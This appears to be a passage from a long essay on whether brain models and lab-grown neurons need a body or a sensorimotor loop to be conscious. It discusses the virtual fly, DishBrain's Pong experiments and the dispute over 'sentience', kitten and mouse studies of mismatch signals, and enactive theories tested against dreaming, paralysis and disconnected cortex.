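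The result walked very much like a fly in a closed loop, with sensory signals from the moving legs continually driving the simulated worm neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike movement is possible without a biologically faithful brain model, and that the worm network only supplied varied activity for the trained part to use.

The researchers suggest that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they did not test one. A reviewer asked them to do so, and to test a shuffled version of the worm's connectome. Another reviewer questioned whether the result was as meaningless as they claimed. Worm circuits can produce rhythms, and walking is rhythmic, so training may have made use of an existing rhythm. The same reviewer suspected that the method would work less well for visual navigation. These are reasonable objections to the claim that any wiring would do,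 but the experiment still shows that a very inaccurate brain model can produce convincing walking.

One of the reviewers also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was wrong if they had started with a fly connectome and sensible sensory connections. The controls in the fly study partly answer this. If a rewired network performs just as well, the original wiring isn't needed. If it performs much worse, the next step is to replace the original network's output with something simpler, such as a constant. Minnick and colleagues ran both tests and found that their network provided something the rewired one did not, but that a constant could replace its output for odour steering.

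The problem therefore also arises with hand-written interfaces, because even a short rule can produce much of the behaviour. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that modellers often have to leave properties that are difficult to measure, such as the strength of a body's actuators, as free parameters. Until someone measures these properties, every virtual animal will need some component that an engineer has written or trained, and a good performance may be due to that component.

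### From behaviour to experience

A closed-loop run is a good way to test whether a model's outputs can perform a task. An open-loop query can show that DNa02 excites the leg neurons on one side, but this excitation becomes a turn in the wrong direction only when the model drives the virtual body. The closed-loop run also shows whether the simulated fly can recover from a bad start.

The virtual fly's behaviour is a poor guide to what happens inside the model. The fly found odours even when its odour code was faulty, and even when a fixed number replaced its mushroom body. It learned to turn away whether or not it had associated the odour with anything. According to recurrent-processing and workspace theories, consciousness depends on internal processes, and these could differ between two flies that behave identically.

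A virtual fly's behaviour is evidence about its brain model only to the extent that the brain model produces it. People judge whether animals are conscious partly by their behaviour, and if a real fly learned to avoid a smell, that might count as modest evidence of experience. The real fly's nervous system has to produce the avoidance, and researchers can ask whether it does so in the way that conscious animals do. It can be consistent to discount the same behaviour in a virtual fly, because a programmer may have written a rule that turns the fly away from the smell.

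A theory could also give the loop itself a role in experience, as enactive theories do. On such a theory, the fly's success would show that some kind of loop exists, but a working thermostat would show that too. Whether a virtual body is enough on these theories is a separate question.

The learning experiment could mislead people about suffering. Researchers who study sentience use "valence" to mean how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. In the virtual fly, the word refers to the difference between two spike counts, divided by 37.35. The output rule uses only that number, so an experimenter could presumably make an untrained fly turn away from the odour by setting the number to −0.33. The avoidance is therefore very weak evidence that the trained fly finds the odour unpleasant.

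## Living neurons playing a simulated game

In the virtual fly, hand-written rules did most of the steering towards odours. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) gave neurons much more control in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew living neurons on a chip and used the cells' activity to move the paddle in a simplified version of Pong, an early video game in which the player returns a bouncing ball. Their system, DishBrain, comes from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne.

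The simulated fly network was silent until something stimulated it, but a living culture of neurons fires spontaneously. The culture's connections can change with experience, and nobody can return it to an earlier state. It therefore has internal recurrence, persistent state and plasticity whether or not it is playing the game, so it is a good system for studying what feedback through the world adds.

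### From spikes to the paddle and back

In the first experiments, each chip held about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The chip recorded from up to 1,024 electrodes and stimulated the cells through eight others in a "sensory" area.

The software chose which of the eight electrodes to activate based on the ball's position relative to the paddle. It sent pulses faster as the ball approached, from 4 a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds, it counted spikes in areas of the chip that the researchers had labelled "up" and "down", and moved the paddle in the direction with more activity. The software corrected for cultures that were naturally more active in one area, but it had no trained decoder, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

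In pilot tests, the software sometimes counted its own pulses as neural activity, which may have made control chips appear to play. The final version ignored the motor recordings while it was sending a pulse.

After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times. Stimulation then stopped for another four seconds, and a new ball set off in a random direction.

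The researchers based this on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to this theory, living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If so, random stimulation should work as a penalty, and the cells should learn to avoid it by hitting the ball.

### How much the cultures improved

The first experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Kagan and colleagues compared the playing cultures with three controls: chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a paddle driven by random noise. Only the playing cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and during those last 15 minutes they outperformed every control. The human-cell cultures started worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them level with the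 chips.

The playing sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures, so there were fewer independent tests than sessions. The learning also didn't clearly last from one session to the next.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss:

- Random stimulation: 27 cultures received the feedback described above.
- Silence: 17 cultures received no stimulation for the same length of time, followed by a new ball. Hits produced no special signal either.
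- No feedback: for 15 cultures, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued.

Only the cultures that received random stimulation improved significantly during a session. In the last 15 minutes, both they and the cultures that received silence did better than those with no feedback, but the silence group's advantage was smaller.

The original paper's statistical tests show little about how well the cells played. Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, report the average number of hits per miss, which is how the original paper defines rally length. The last two columns of the table describe the cells' activity.

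| Condition | Sessions | Hits per miss | Deviation from criticality | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest (no stimulation) | 209 | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.914 |
| No feedback | 95 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.960 |
| Silence after a miss | 119 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.970 |
| Random stimulation after a miss | 113 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.956 |

At these ratios, cultures hit roughly 43% of balls at rest and 47% with random stimulation after misses. The effect is statistically strong but would be hard to notice in a single game.

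The difference between silence and random stimulation in the table is small enough to be due to chance. This weakens the case that the random pulses caused most of the effect, since a pause and a restart worked nearly as well. Kagan and colleagues reply that the restart is itself unpredictable, because the new ball can go in any direction.

The no-feedback condition is called open-loop, but it probably wasn't an open-loop query in the sense used so far. The stimulation depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, so a culture that moved the paddle still changed its own next input. The condition removed the interruption after a miss. Only the resting cultures had no influence on their input, because they received none.

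The experiment therefore shows that the consequences of a miss matter for learning, but it does not show how a culture would respond to the same stimulation if the culture had no control over it. Researchers could test this by recording the stimulation during one culture's game and playing it to another. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation patterns differed between their conditions, and they suggest using stimulation decoupled from the environment in future work.

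### Activity near a critical point

A network is near a critical point when its activity, on average, neither dies out nor keeps growing. The branching ratio, m, measures this. If N(t) neurons are active at one moment, the expected number at the next is

N(t+1) = m × N(t) + h

where h is activity caused from outside. Suppose 100 neurons are active and h is zero. After ten steps of 50 milliseconds, about 41 would be active at the resting cultures' ratio of 0.914, and about 64 at the ratio of 0.956 for cultures with random stimulation after misses. At a ratio of exactly 1, all 100 would be.

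The deviation from criticality is based on avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread through the network. Near a critical point, avalanches of duration D occur with a frequency proportional to D^−α, and avalanches of size S with a frequency proportional to S^−τ. Their average size grows in proportion to D^β. At the critical point itself, theory predicts that

β = (α − 1) / (τ − 1)

The deviation is the gap between this prediction and the measured β, so it is zero for a perfectly critical network.

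Habibollahi and colleagues first compared 192 game sessions with 116 resting sessions from 14 cultures. The cultures were closer to criticality during the game, and a classifier using three measures of criticality told the two kinds of session apart with up to 92% accuracy. But the cells received electrical stimulation only during the game, so the classifier may have been detecting the stimulation rather than an effect of playing.

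The feedback experiment supports this interpretation. Most of the shift towards criticality occurred even without feedback, and the deviation from criticality did not differ significantly between that condition and random stimulation after misses. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that structured input alone may be enough to bring a culture near criticality, while learning also requires feedback. Cultures with a higher branching ratio played better, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance.

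Other researchers have linked near-critical activity to consciousness because it seems to break down when people are unconscious. If it also appears in a single layer of cells receiving pulses from eight electrodes, it is poor evidence of consciousness by itself. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, 2024) drew this conclusion and proposed testing other suggested markers in the same way.

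The paper argues that experiments on humans are hard to interpret because people have to pay attention to an experience, remember it and report it, which produces brain activity that is hard to separate from the experience itself. A culture of neurons does far less. If a marker appears in a simple culture, it evidently doesn't require a complex brain. If careful tests find it in humans but never in animals or cultures, it may depend on structures that only humans have. Researchers could also make cultures more complex, or change their stimulation, and see when the marker first appears. The paper calls this approach "experimental neuroethics".

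The method works well for finding out what a marker requires. It is less able to show that a marker fails to track consciousness, because that conclusion assumes the culture isn't conscious. Most people would accept this assumption for a flat layer of cells, but it becomes less safe as cultures become more complex, which is when a reliable marker would be most useful. Kagan and Loeffler declare a commercial interest in such experiments, since both work for Cortical Labs and have an interest in related patents.

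### The dispute over "sentience"

In their 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues conclude that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior when embodied in a simulated game-world". They define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They add that a sentient system has to learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and work out from its senses when to act, but none of this requires the system to feel anything.

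The phrase reached the public without its definition. An AFP report carried by Medical Xpress (2022) began by saying that brain cells in a dish could play Pong, "thus demonstrating" intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, called the work "super cool" but described the cells' behaviour as simple circuit responses.

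Thirty researchers objected to the paper in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the widespread negative reaction among scientists was legitimate, and singled out the claim about intelligent and sentient behaviour.

In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied that they had meant the word "sentience" to be deflationary. Work on the free energy principle gives everyday words technical meanings. "Surprise", for example, measures how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They denied overselling the research, but accepted that they had omitted some earlier studies that Balci and colleagues identified. They proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard terms.

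A glossary would help people who read the paper, but not the much larger number who see only the title. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. Avoiding the word seems better than defining it, since "responsive" or "adaptive" would have described the result just as well.

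The short definition is also very broad. Kagan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cultures learned to separate mixed signals without affecting their input. Those cultures adapted to sensory impressions, so they would count as sentient unless the definition also required action. The simulated fly that learned to turn away from an odour might also meet the short definition.

Much of the reaction was probably to the game. The resting cultures in the same study were alive, spontaneously active and connected to a paddle, but it would sound odd to say they were playing. The cells received only electrical pulses, and the ball and paddle existed only in the software. If the researchers had displayed the same loop as a moving dot on a graph, the neurons would have done the same thing, but fewer people would have wondered what it was like for them.

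### Whether the training could be unpleasant

In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) accept the DishBrain paper's definition of sentience for the sake of argument and ask whether such a system could suffer. They note that some ethicists had considered brain organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of lab-grown neural tissue, less of a moral concern because they lacked inputs or outputs. DishBrain has both, though it isn't an organoid.

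Their argument uses the DishBrain team's own theory, the free energy principle, which Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have extended to consciousness. In Solms's account, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. DishBrain's software is designed to create uncertainty after every miss. If the account is right, and a culture is complex enough to be conscious, the training might work by causing displeasure.

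Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain is complex enough, because it has about a million neurons and a human brain has nearly 100 billion. They also consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's conditions for suffering, which are that a system is conscious, has a model of itself that lets it experience a negative state as its own, and cannot distance itself from that state. They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but think a more advanced version might. Until there is some agreement about consciousness and how to measure it, they want limits on the number and types of neurons, the uses of such systems and the length of experiments.

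The link between uncertainty and displeasure is the weakest step. Someone can accept the free energy principle as an explanation of how neurons learn without believing that uncertainty feels like anything. Solms and Friston themselves don't think every system that makes predictions is conscious. Milford and colleagues also report that Kagan and others had earlier opposed precautionary restrictions, arguing that there was no evidence of consciousness and that the research could bring large benefits.

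The argument also gives little reason to regulate closed loops in particular. A culture that received random pulses it could not avoid would face at least as much uncertainty as one that could learn to avoid them. Silence would not necessarily be kinder. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy, or disorder, of the cells' responses as a rough measure of surprise. Relative to the number of spikes, entropy was higher after the silent pauses than after the random pulses.

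### From Pong to Doom

Later work has focused more on what the neurons can do. Kagan told AFP that a machine-learning algorithm needs thousands of examples, whereas a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares mouse and human cultures in DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns by trial and error. This is a fair test of learning speed, but even if the neurons clearly learned faster, that would not show whether they experience anything.

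By March 2026, Cortical Labs had moved its neurons on to Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993. Yalın (2026) asked "who was playing?" in a blog post that described human neurons moving through corridors, responding to enemies and learning. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, from the newsletter Cognitive Wonderland, is more sceptical, noting that the system played badly and combined the neurons with an AI component. The cells seem to have learned something, but it is unclear how much they contributed, and the AI might have played better without them.

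Like the worm connectome in a fly's body, the Doom system uses a trained decoder, which the original DishBrain did not have. Researchers could check how much the cells contribute by replacing their signals with random noise and retraining the AI. If the system then played just as well, the answer to Yalın's question would be the AI.

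## Animals that do and do not control what they see: what enactive theories require

The DishBrain researchers did not play the stimulation from one culture's game to another, so they could not separate the effect of the pulses from the effect of controlling them. Richard Held and Alan Hein made this kind of comparison with kittens in 1963. Enactive theorists often cite their study because they think animals perceive by acting, and half of the kittens grew up seeing things without being able to act on them.

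### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten, harnessed to one end of a pivoting bar, could walk in circles. Its movements carried the other kitten, which sat in a small basket at the opposite end. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

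After several weeks, the researchers put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below one side and a steep drop below the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The kittens that had ridden behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding in a basket had simply made the earlier kittens passive. Each kitten in the new experiment walked with one eye open and rode with the other open. On the cliff, the kittens succeeded with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other, so a general habit of sitting still can't explain the failures.

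Lack of attention is a better alternative explanation. Walk and colleagues (1988) gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see the drop without walking. Kittens that got as much light but had less to interest them did not. Walking is therefore unnecessary for learning to see the drop, although all these kittens could still move their eyes and so had some control over their view.

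In Held's experiments with adults, people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side adapted if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they drove the wheelchair themselves, which suggests that control in general matters less than practice with a particular movement. Other researchers then found adaptation in passive participants, and by the late 1970s the usual view was that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

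These experiments measured how animals and people learn to use vision. They did not show that the kittens in the basket had no visual experience, and it would be surprising if they had none.

### Efference copies and mismatch signals

If a person gently pushes the side of one eye, the world seems to jump. When the person looks to one side, the image can move just as far across the retina, but the world seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that the brain uses an efference copy, a copy of its command to the eye muscles, to predict how the image will shift, and then discounts that shift. The brain sends no such command when a finger pushes the eye, so it doesn't predict the shift or discount it.

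A running animal should be able to make a similar prediction, because the speed at which the scene flows past depends on how fast it runs. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) tested this with mice whose running controlled a virtual scene. When the scene stopped for a moment while the mouse ran on, some neurons in V1 responded strongly. These neurons responded less when a mouse standing still saw a replay of the same stop. The researchers called the strong response a mismatch signal, because it seemed to reflect the difference between the motion the mouse should have seen and the motion it saw.

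If mice have to learn this prediction, a mouse that has never controlled its view should lack it. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes an experiment on this question that Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller first published in 2017. Their mice lived in the dark from birth apart from six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor. The mice ran in pairs, each on its own treadmill in front of its own screen. One mouse's running moved the scene on both screens, while the other mouse could run freely but had no effect on what it saw.

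This comparison is cleaner than the one with kittens because both mice moved under their own power. The second mouse's treadmill sessions were an open-loop query of a living animal, except that its eye movements still changed what it saw.

The team then let every mouse control its own scene and stopped the scene for one second at random moments. In mice with coupled experience, 38.3% of 2,259 excitatory neurons responded to the stops, compared with 20.2% of 2,104 in mice with uncoupled experience. When the team replayed the stops to mice standing still, the coupled group showed no overall response. The uncoupled group responded about as strongly as when they had control, so their neurons may have been reacting only to the scene stopping.

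The two groups responded similarly to the start of running and to the start of visual motion, so their experience had mainly changed how neurons combined the two. In another set of mice, both groups learned to steer through a virtual world within six one-hour sessions. The groups' mismatch responses became similar over eight days of more normal experience, so the uncoupled mice could quickly learn what they had missed.

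### Subtracting what the mouse sees from what it expects

Attinger and his colleagues explain the signal as a subtraction. If R is the mouse's running speed and V is the speed of the scene, a mismatch neuron's response is roughly

r = aR − bV

with a minimum of zero. The weights a and b depend on experience. Running excites the neuron, and visual motion inhibits it through other cells. When the team used light to activate those inhibitory cells during a stop, the mismatch response disappeared. In a related project led by Marcus Leinweber, they traced the running signal to a secondary motor area, where one would expect to find an efference copy. Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, found the same opposition between running and visual motion when they recorded from inside individual neurons. People seem to have a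 version of the signal too. Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, looked for it in volunteers who could walk around.

However, a neuron could produce much the same response without predicting anything. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice striped patterns that drifted at a speed unrelated to their running and sometimes stopped. Of 1,019 neurons, 60% responded reliably to the stops, and the responses were stronger when the mice were running. About 13% of neurons met the criteria that earlier studies used to identify mismatch neurons, even though these mice had no control over the patterns and so nothing to predict. The neurons that became more active during a stop mostly preferred still or slow patterns, and running is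 known to amplify visual responses. These neurons also had no preference for front-to-back motion, which is what a running mouse normally sees.

A stricter test compares a stop in a closed loop with the same stop replayed while the mouse is running. The next table shows what the subtraction predicts if a and b are both 1. Speeds are in centimetres per second, and the rise is the response during the stop minus the response just before it.

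| Situation | Running speed | Scene speed before the stop | Response before | Response during | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Replay of a slower scene, mouse running | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Replay of a faster scene, mouse running | 20 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Replay, mouse standing still | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a given running speed, a replay never produces a bigger rise than the closed loop and sometimes produces a smaller one. The average for replays to a running mouse should therefore fall between the averages for the other two conditions. A neuron that simply responds more to still patterns, and more during running, should respond the same way in the closed loop as in a replay to a running mouse.

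Vasilevskaya and colleagues made this comparison by reanalysing recordings that included Attinger's. According to Muzzu and Saleem's *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), mice with coupled experience showed the intermediate response to replays that the subtraction predicts, while mice with uncoupled experience responded about equally to stops in the closed loop and in replays during running. Muzzu and Saleem accept this as convincing evidence of mismatch responses in the coupled group as a whole, but point out that nobody had yet used the stricter test to identify individual mismatch neurons or study normally raised mice.

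Attinger's 38.3% is therefore probably too high a count of true mismatch neurons, and the 20.2% may not include any. Widmer (2022) describes the responses as absent in mice raised without coupling, which fits the stricter test better than the original percentages do.

The subtraction is also less welcome to enactive theorists in one respect, because it uses only the running signal and the visual motion. If a mouse happened to run at exactly the recorded speed throughout a replay, the neuron would respond as it did in the closed loop, even though the mouse no longer controlled the scene.

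### What a model fitted to passive viewing cannot have learned

The fitted model of mouse visual cortex learned from mice whose running never affected the film. In terms of Muzzu and Saleem's distinction, it could learn that running strengthens a neuron's response to a still pattern, but not how responses differ between a closed loop and a replay.

The real mice had presumably walked around their cages and learned how the view changes as they move. Their brains may well have contained the weights for the subtraction, but recordings made while they watched a film that did not respond to their movements would give the model little information about those weights.

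Eye movements are a partial exception, since the model could have learned some of their effects from the pupil's position. But an efference copy is available before the eye moves, whereas the model receives the eye's current position.

Researchers could fit a better model without a virtual body. They could record mice in a closed-loop corridor with random stops, replay the same scenes to them, and train a model on both sets of recordings. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* describes a network that learns to predict upcoming visual motion from inputs that include running speed. When the visual motion stops, the part of the network that corresponds to the upper layers of cortex produces a mismatch signal that grows in proportion to running speed, as it does in mice. Researchers can therefore use an open-loop query to show that a model has learned how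 movement changes the view.

A model trained this way would still have learned very little compared with a mouse. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* notes that virtual reality restricts mice to moving forwards and backwards, with a fixed ratio between their steps and the motion they see. A free mouse also turns, climbs and passes objects at different distances.

*Mus siliconus* (2026), a position paper on digital twins of the mouse, argues that a twin should include the nervous system, body and environment in a closed loop from the start, because behaviour arises from their continuous interaction. This is a good argument if the aim is to explain behaviour. Whether a mouse's experience also depends on all three is a philosophical question, and enactive theorists give at least two answers.

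### Sensorimotor accounts: knowing how the view will change

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë describe seeing as a way of exploring the world that depends on mastery of "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules that relate movements to changes in sensation. For example, the image of a plate grows as a person walks towards it, becomes a narrower ellipse as the plate tilts, and vanishes when the person's eyes close. Hearing follows different rules, which they argue is why it feels different from seeing.

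The mastery is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. O'Regan and Noë accept that even a missile guidance system has a little of it, since the missile can make the image of its target grow predictably by speeding up. They hold that visual awareness also requires a perceiver to use this mastery in thinking and planning, so they don't conclude that the missile is conscious.

The account is unclear about whether people must be moving, or able to move, while they see. In the masking experiments, people saw images that vanished before they could move their eyes. If seeing required actual exploration, they should have seen nothing. O'Regan and Noë can reply that perceivers only need to be ready for the changes that a movement would bring. But this readiness looks like a state of the brain, trained by experience. In a 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*, the philosopher Ned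 Block objected that action might cause experiences without being part of them. Similarly, someone might need lessons to play the piano, but the lessons aren't part of a later performance.

The results from kittens and mice fit Block's description at least as well as Noë's. They show that an animal's control over what it sees affects what its visual system learns. After training, a mouse's neurons might respond the same way to any matching combination of running and visual motion.

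### Autopoietic accounts: a body that keeps itself alive

The other enactive tradition begins with living things. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the parts that carry them out. For example, a bacterium's chemical reactions build the membrane that holds the reacting chemicals in, and the bacterium falls apart if those reactions stop.

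Evan Thompson develops this into an account of mind in *Mind in Life* (2007). Sugar is food only for an organism that needs it, so a bacterium swimming towards sugar is acting on something that is good or bad for it. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for anything to be good or bad for an organism, the organism must not only hold together but also detect when conditions are getting worse and act before it dies. Thompson thinks human consciousness is an elaborate form of this activity, in which the nervous system and the rest of the body regulate each other, but he doesn't claim that every cell is conscious.

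DishBrain is an awkward case for this view. Unlike simulated neurons, its neurons are living cells that maintain themselves, and connecting them to a paddle put them in a closed loop with the game. But the game had no bearing on their survival, because the laboratory kept them alive whether they hit the ball or missed it.

Diego Cosmelli and Thompson apply the view to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010). Philosophers often suppose that such a brain, connected to a computer that supplies the right signals, would have the same experiences as a person. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the equipment would have to do.

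The vat would first have to keep the brain alive. A brain needs oxygen and sugar, and the right temperature, pressure and hormones. Its needs change from moment to moment with the activity of its neurons, and it normally helps to regulate the organs that meet them. The vat would have to respond to the brain in much the same way as a heart, lungs and glands do.

The computer would also have to adjust its signals to what the brain does. A brain is always active, and incoming signals modify this activity rather than starting it, so a fixed sequence of signals would soon stop matching what the brain was doing. If the brain sent a command to turn the head, the next signals would have to be those of a turned head. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that equipment able to do all this would amount to a substitute body. The thought experiment would then not show that the brain can do without one.

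An experiment on real brains supports the first part of the argument. In 2019, a team at Yale partly restored the metabolism of pig brains four hours after death, using pumps, filters, an artificial blood supply and drugs. This elaborate equipment kept cells working for six hours, but the team saw no sign of the organised electrical activity that accompanies consciousness. They had deliberately included a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show what the brains might have done without it.

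But a body might still be only a life-support system for a brain, with experience occurring entirely within the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that the brain and body affect each other in so many ways that nobody can distinguish in practice between supporting an experience and being part of it. This reasonably challenges anyone who claims to know that the brain alone is enough, but it isn't positive evidence that the body is part of the experience, since two things can be hard to separate and still have different roles.

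The first half of the argument doesn't apply to a brain model, because a simulated neuron doesn't need oxygen. The second half still applies, because if a model is active on its own and sends out commands, a prepared film will soon fail to match them.

### An indicator that a simulation could meet

Butlin and colleagues also have an indicator for embodiment. A system meets this indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. For example, a mouse would meet it by discounting the visual motion caused by its own running.

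The indicator includes the part of the enactive tradition that a computer could implement, but not the requirement to be alive. This is consistent with the computational functionalism that Butlin and colleagues assume for their whole list. They discuss a network that controls a simulated rodent as a possible case. A virtual body would be enough, as long as its movements changed its sensory input in ways the network had learned to predict.

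But a virtual body isn't enough by itself to meet the indicator. The virtual fly could find odours by turning towards whichever side smelled stronger, without predicting the effect of turning. An engineer could test a brain model for the indicator by letting it control a virtual animal, then changing the effect of the animal's steps without warning, so that each one moved the scene twice as far. A model that predicted the effects of its own steps should react differently to this change than to an object speeding up.

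The indicator is also quite easy to meet. A heating system arguably meets it if it learns how quickly the boiler warms a house and uses this to decide when to switch off. This matters less if the indicator is one of fourteen considerations than if someone treats it as a summary of the enactive theory of consciousness.

### Dreaming and paralysis

The most obvious objection to any theory that ties experience to action is that people have vivid experiences when they can hardly act at all. Many dreams occur during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most muscles are paralysed and the sleeper perceives little of the outside world, yet dreamers still see people and places.

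The sleeper's eyes still move. Yuta Senzai and Massimo Scanziani (2022) recorded neurons that represent head direction in mice and found that, during REM sleep, when these neurons behave as if the mouse were turning, the eyes move as they would in a real turn. Dreaming may therefore use the brain's knowledge of how movement and sensation go together, with the brain generating both. This fits a theory that requires mastery of the rules linking movement to sensation, but is hard to reconcile with one that requires ongoing interaction with the world, because turning in a dream does not change what the senses receive from the real surroundings.

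Noë accepts that brain activity alone might be enough for dreams, but argues that this doesn't make it enough for normal perception. Dreams are often less stable than waking life. A line of text may change when the dreamer looks back at it, because no real page keeps it the same. This plausibly explains why perception is so stable, but his concession about dreams covers most of what matters for a brain model, since a model that could only dream would still be conscious.

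Paralysis stops movement but leaves the senses intact. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with curare while they kept him breathing. He remained conscious throughout and later described what had happened around him. His colleagues decided what he saw and heard, and he could do nothing to change it, so his situation was close to that of a brain model in an open-loop query.

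Damage to the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, which can last for years. Patients are awake and aware but cannot speak or move, usually except for blinking and some eye movements. Miriam Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) reply to this apparent counterexample that enactive theorists never meant to equate the body with its muscles. A locked-in patient is still a living system that regulates itself, with help from carers and machines. The patient can also shift attention and learn to use a brain-computer interface, and they count both as activity.

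This reply works well for the autopoietic view. Dreamers, paralysed volunteers and locked-in patients all have beating hearts, changing hormones and brains in constant exchange with their bodies, so their cases don't test whether consciousness needs a living body. They are strong evidence against the version of the sensorimotor view in which experience requires acting at the time, but much weaker evidence against the version that requires mastery, because all these people had moved freely earlier in their lives.

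Someone who had never controlled any of their sensations would be a better test, but could not tell anyone what it was like. Attinger's uncoupled mice perhaps come closest, though even they could move their eyes.

### Cortex that surgeons have disconnected

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, which disconnects most or all of one cerebral hemisphere but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolated cortex gets no signals from the senses and can't control any muscles. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) whether it could still be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that can't influence the outside world or the body, or be influenced by them. If one existed, experience would not need a sensorimotor loop.

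Evidence so far suggests that the isolated cortex is in something like deep sleep. Michele Colombo and colleagues (2025) compared EEG recordings of ten children before surgery and between six months and three years after it. The children were awake, and the connected hemisphere's activity looked normal for wakefulness. The isolated cortex produced large slow waves, fewer than two per second. Its balance of slow and fast activity resembled that of deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

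The surgery removed the cortex's loop, but it also cut the connections from the thalamus and brainstem that normally keep the cortex awake. The recordings can't show which change mattered, so the apparent loss of consciousness isn't clear support for enactive theories. Almost any theory, including recurrent-processing and workspace theories, could require those connections, because cortex in deep sleep doesn't sustain the activity these theories need. Slow waves also don't prove that experience is absent, since people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

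A more informative experiment would restore the arousing input but not the senses or the muscles. If the isolated cortex then showed wakeful activity, the sensorimotor loop would look less important. That result would still be little evidence against the autopoietic view, because the hemisphere would be living tissue in a living body that fed it and regulated its temperature.

The confound is easier to avoid in a brain model, because an engineer can supply whatever background input keeps the simulated cortex active and separately choose whether the model's outputs affect its inputs. But the model can't report whether anything changed for it, so the experiment would only show how its activity differed.

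### What a virtual body adds on each view

A virtual body could help a cortex model meet the requirements of a sensorimotor account, but attaching one to the existing fitted model of mouse cortex would add very little. That model learned almost nothing about how running changes the view, and if its connection strengths stayed fixed, it would not learn this by steering a virtual mouse. The decoder between the model and the body might learn it during training, but then the knowledge would belong to the decoder or the combined system, not to the cortex model.

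A model that learned the rules relating movement to sensation would be a better candidate, particularly if it used them in planning. O'Regan has argued that robots could in principle have feelings if they met his conditions, so he, at least, doesn't require a biological body. On this account, a good simulation of light and movement seems no worse than a real room, since the rules could be the same in both.

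Whether the virtual body has to stay connected depends on the dispute over readiness. If the model only needs to have mastered the rules and be using them, it could do so during an open-loop query that included suitable movement signals, and the body would matter mainly for training the model. If experience requires actual control, disconnecting the body would end the experience, but dreaming and paralysis make this version hard to believe.

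On an autopoietic account, an ordinary virtual body makes no difference, because neither the body nor the cortex model maintains itself. The computer will keep running the virtual mouse even if it walks off a table or goes without food for a week.

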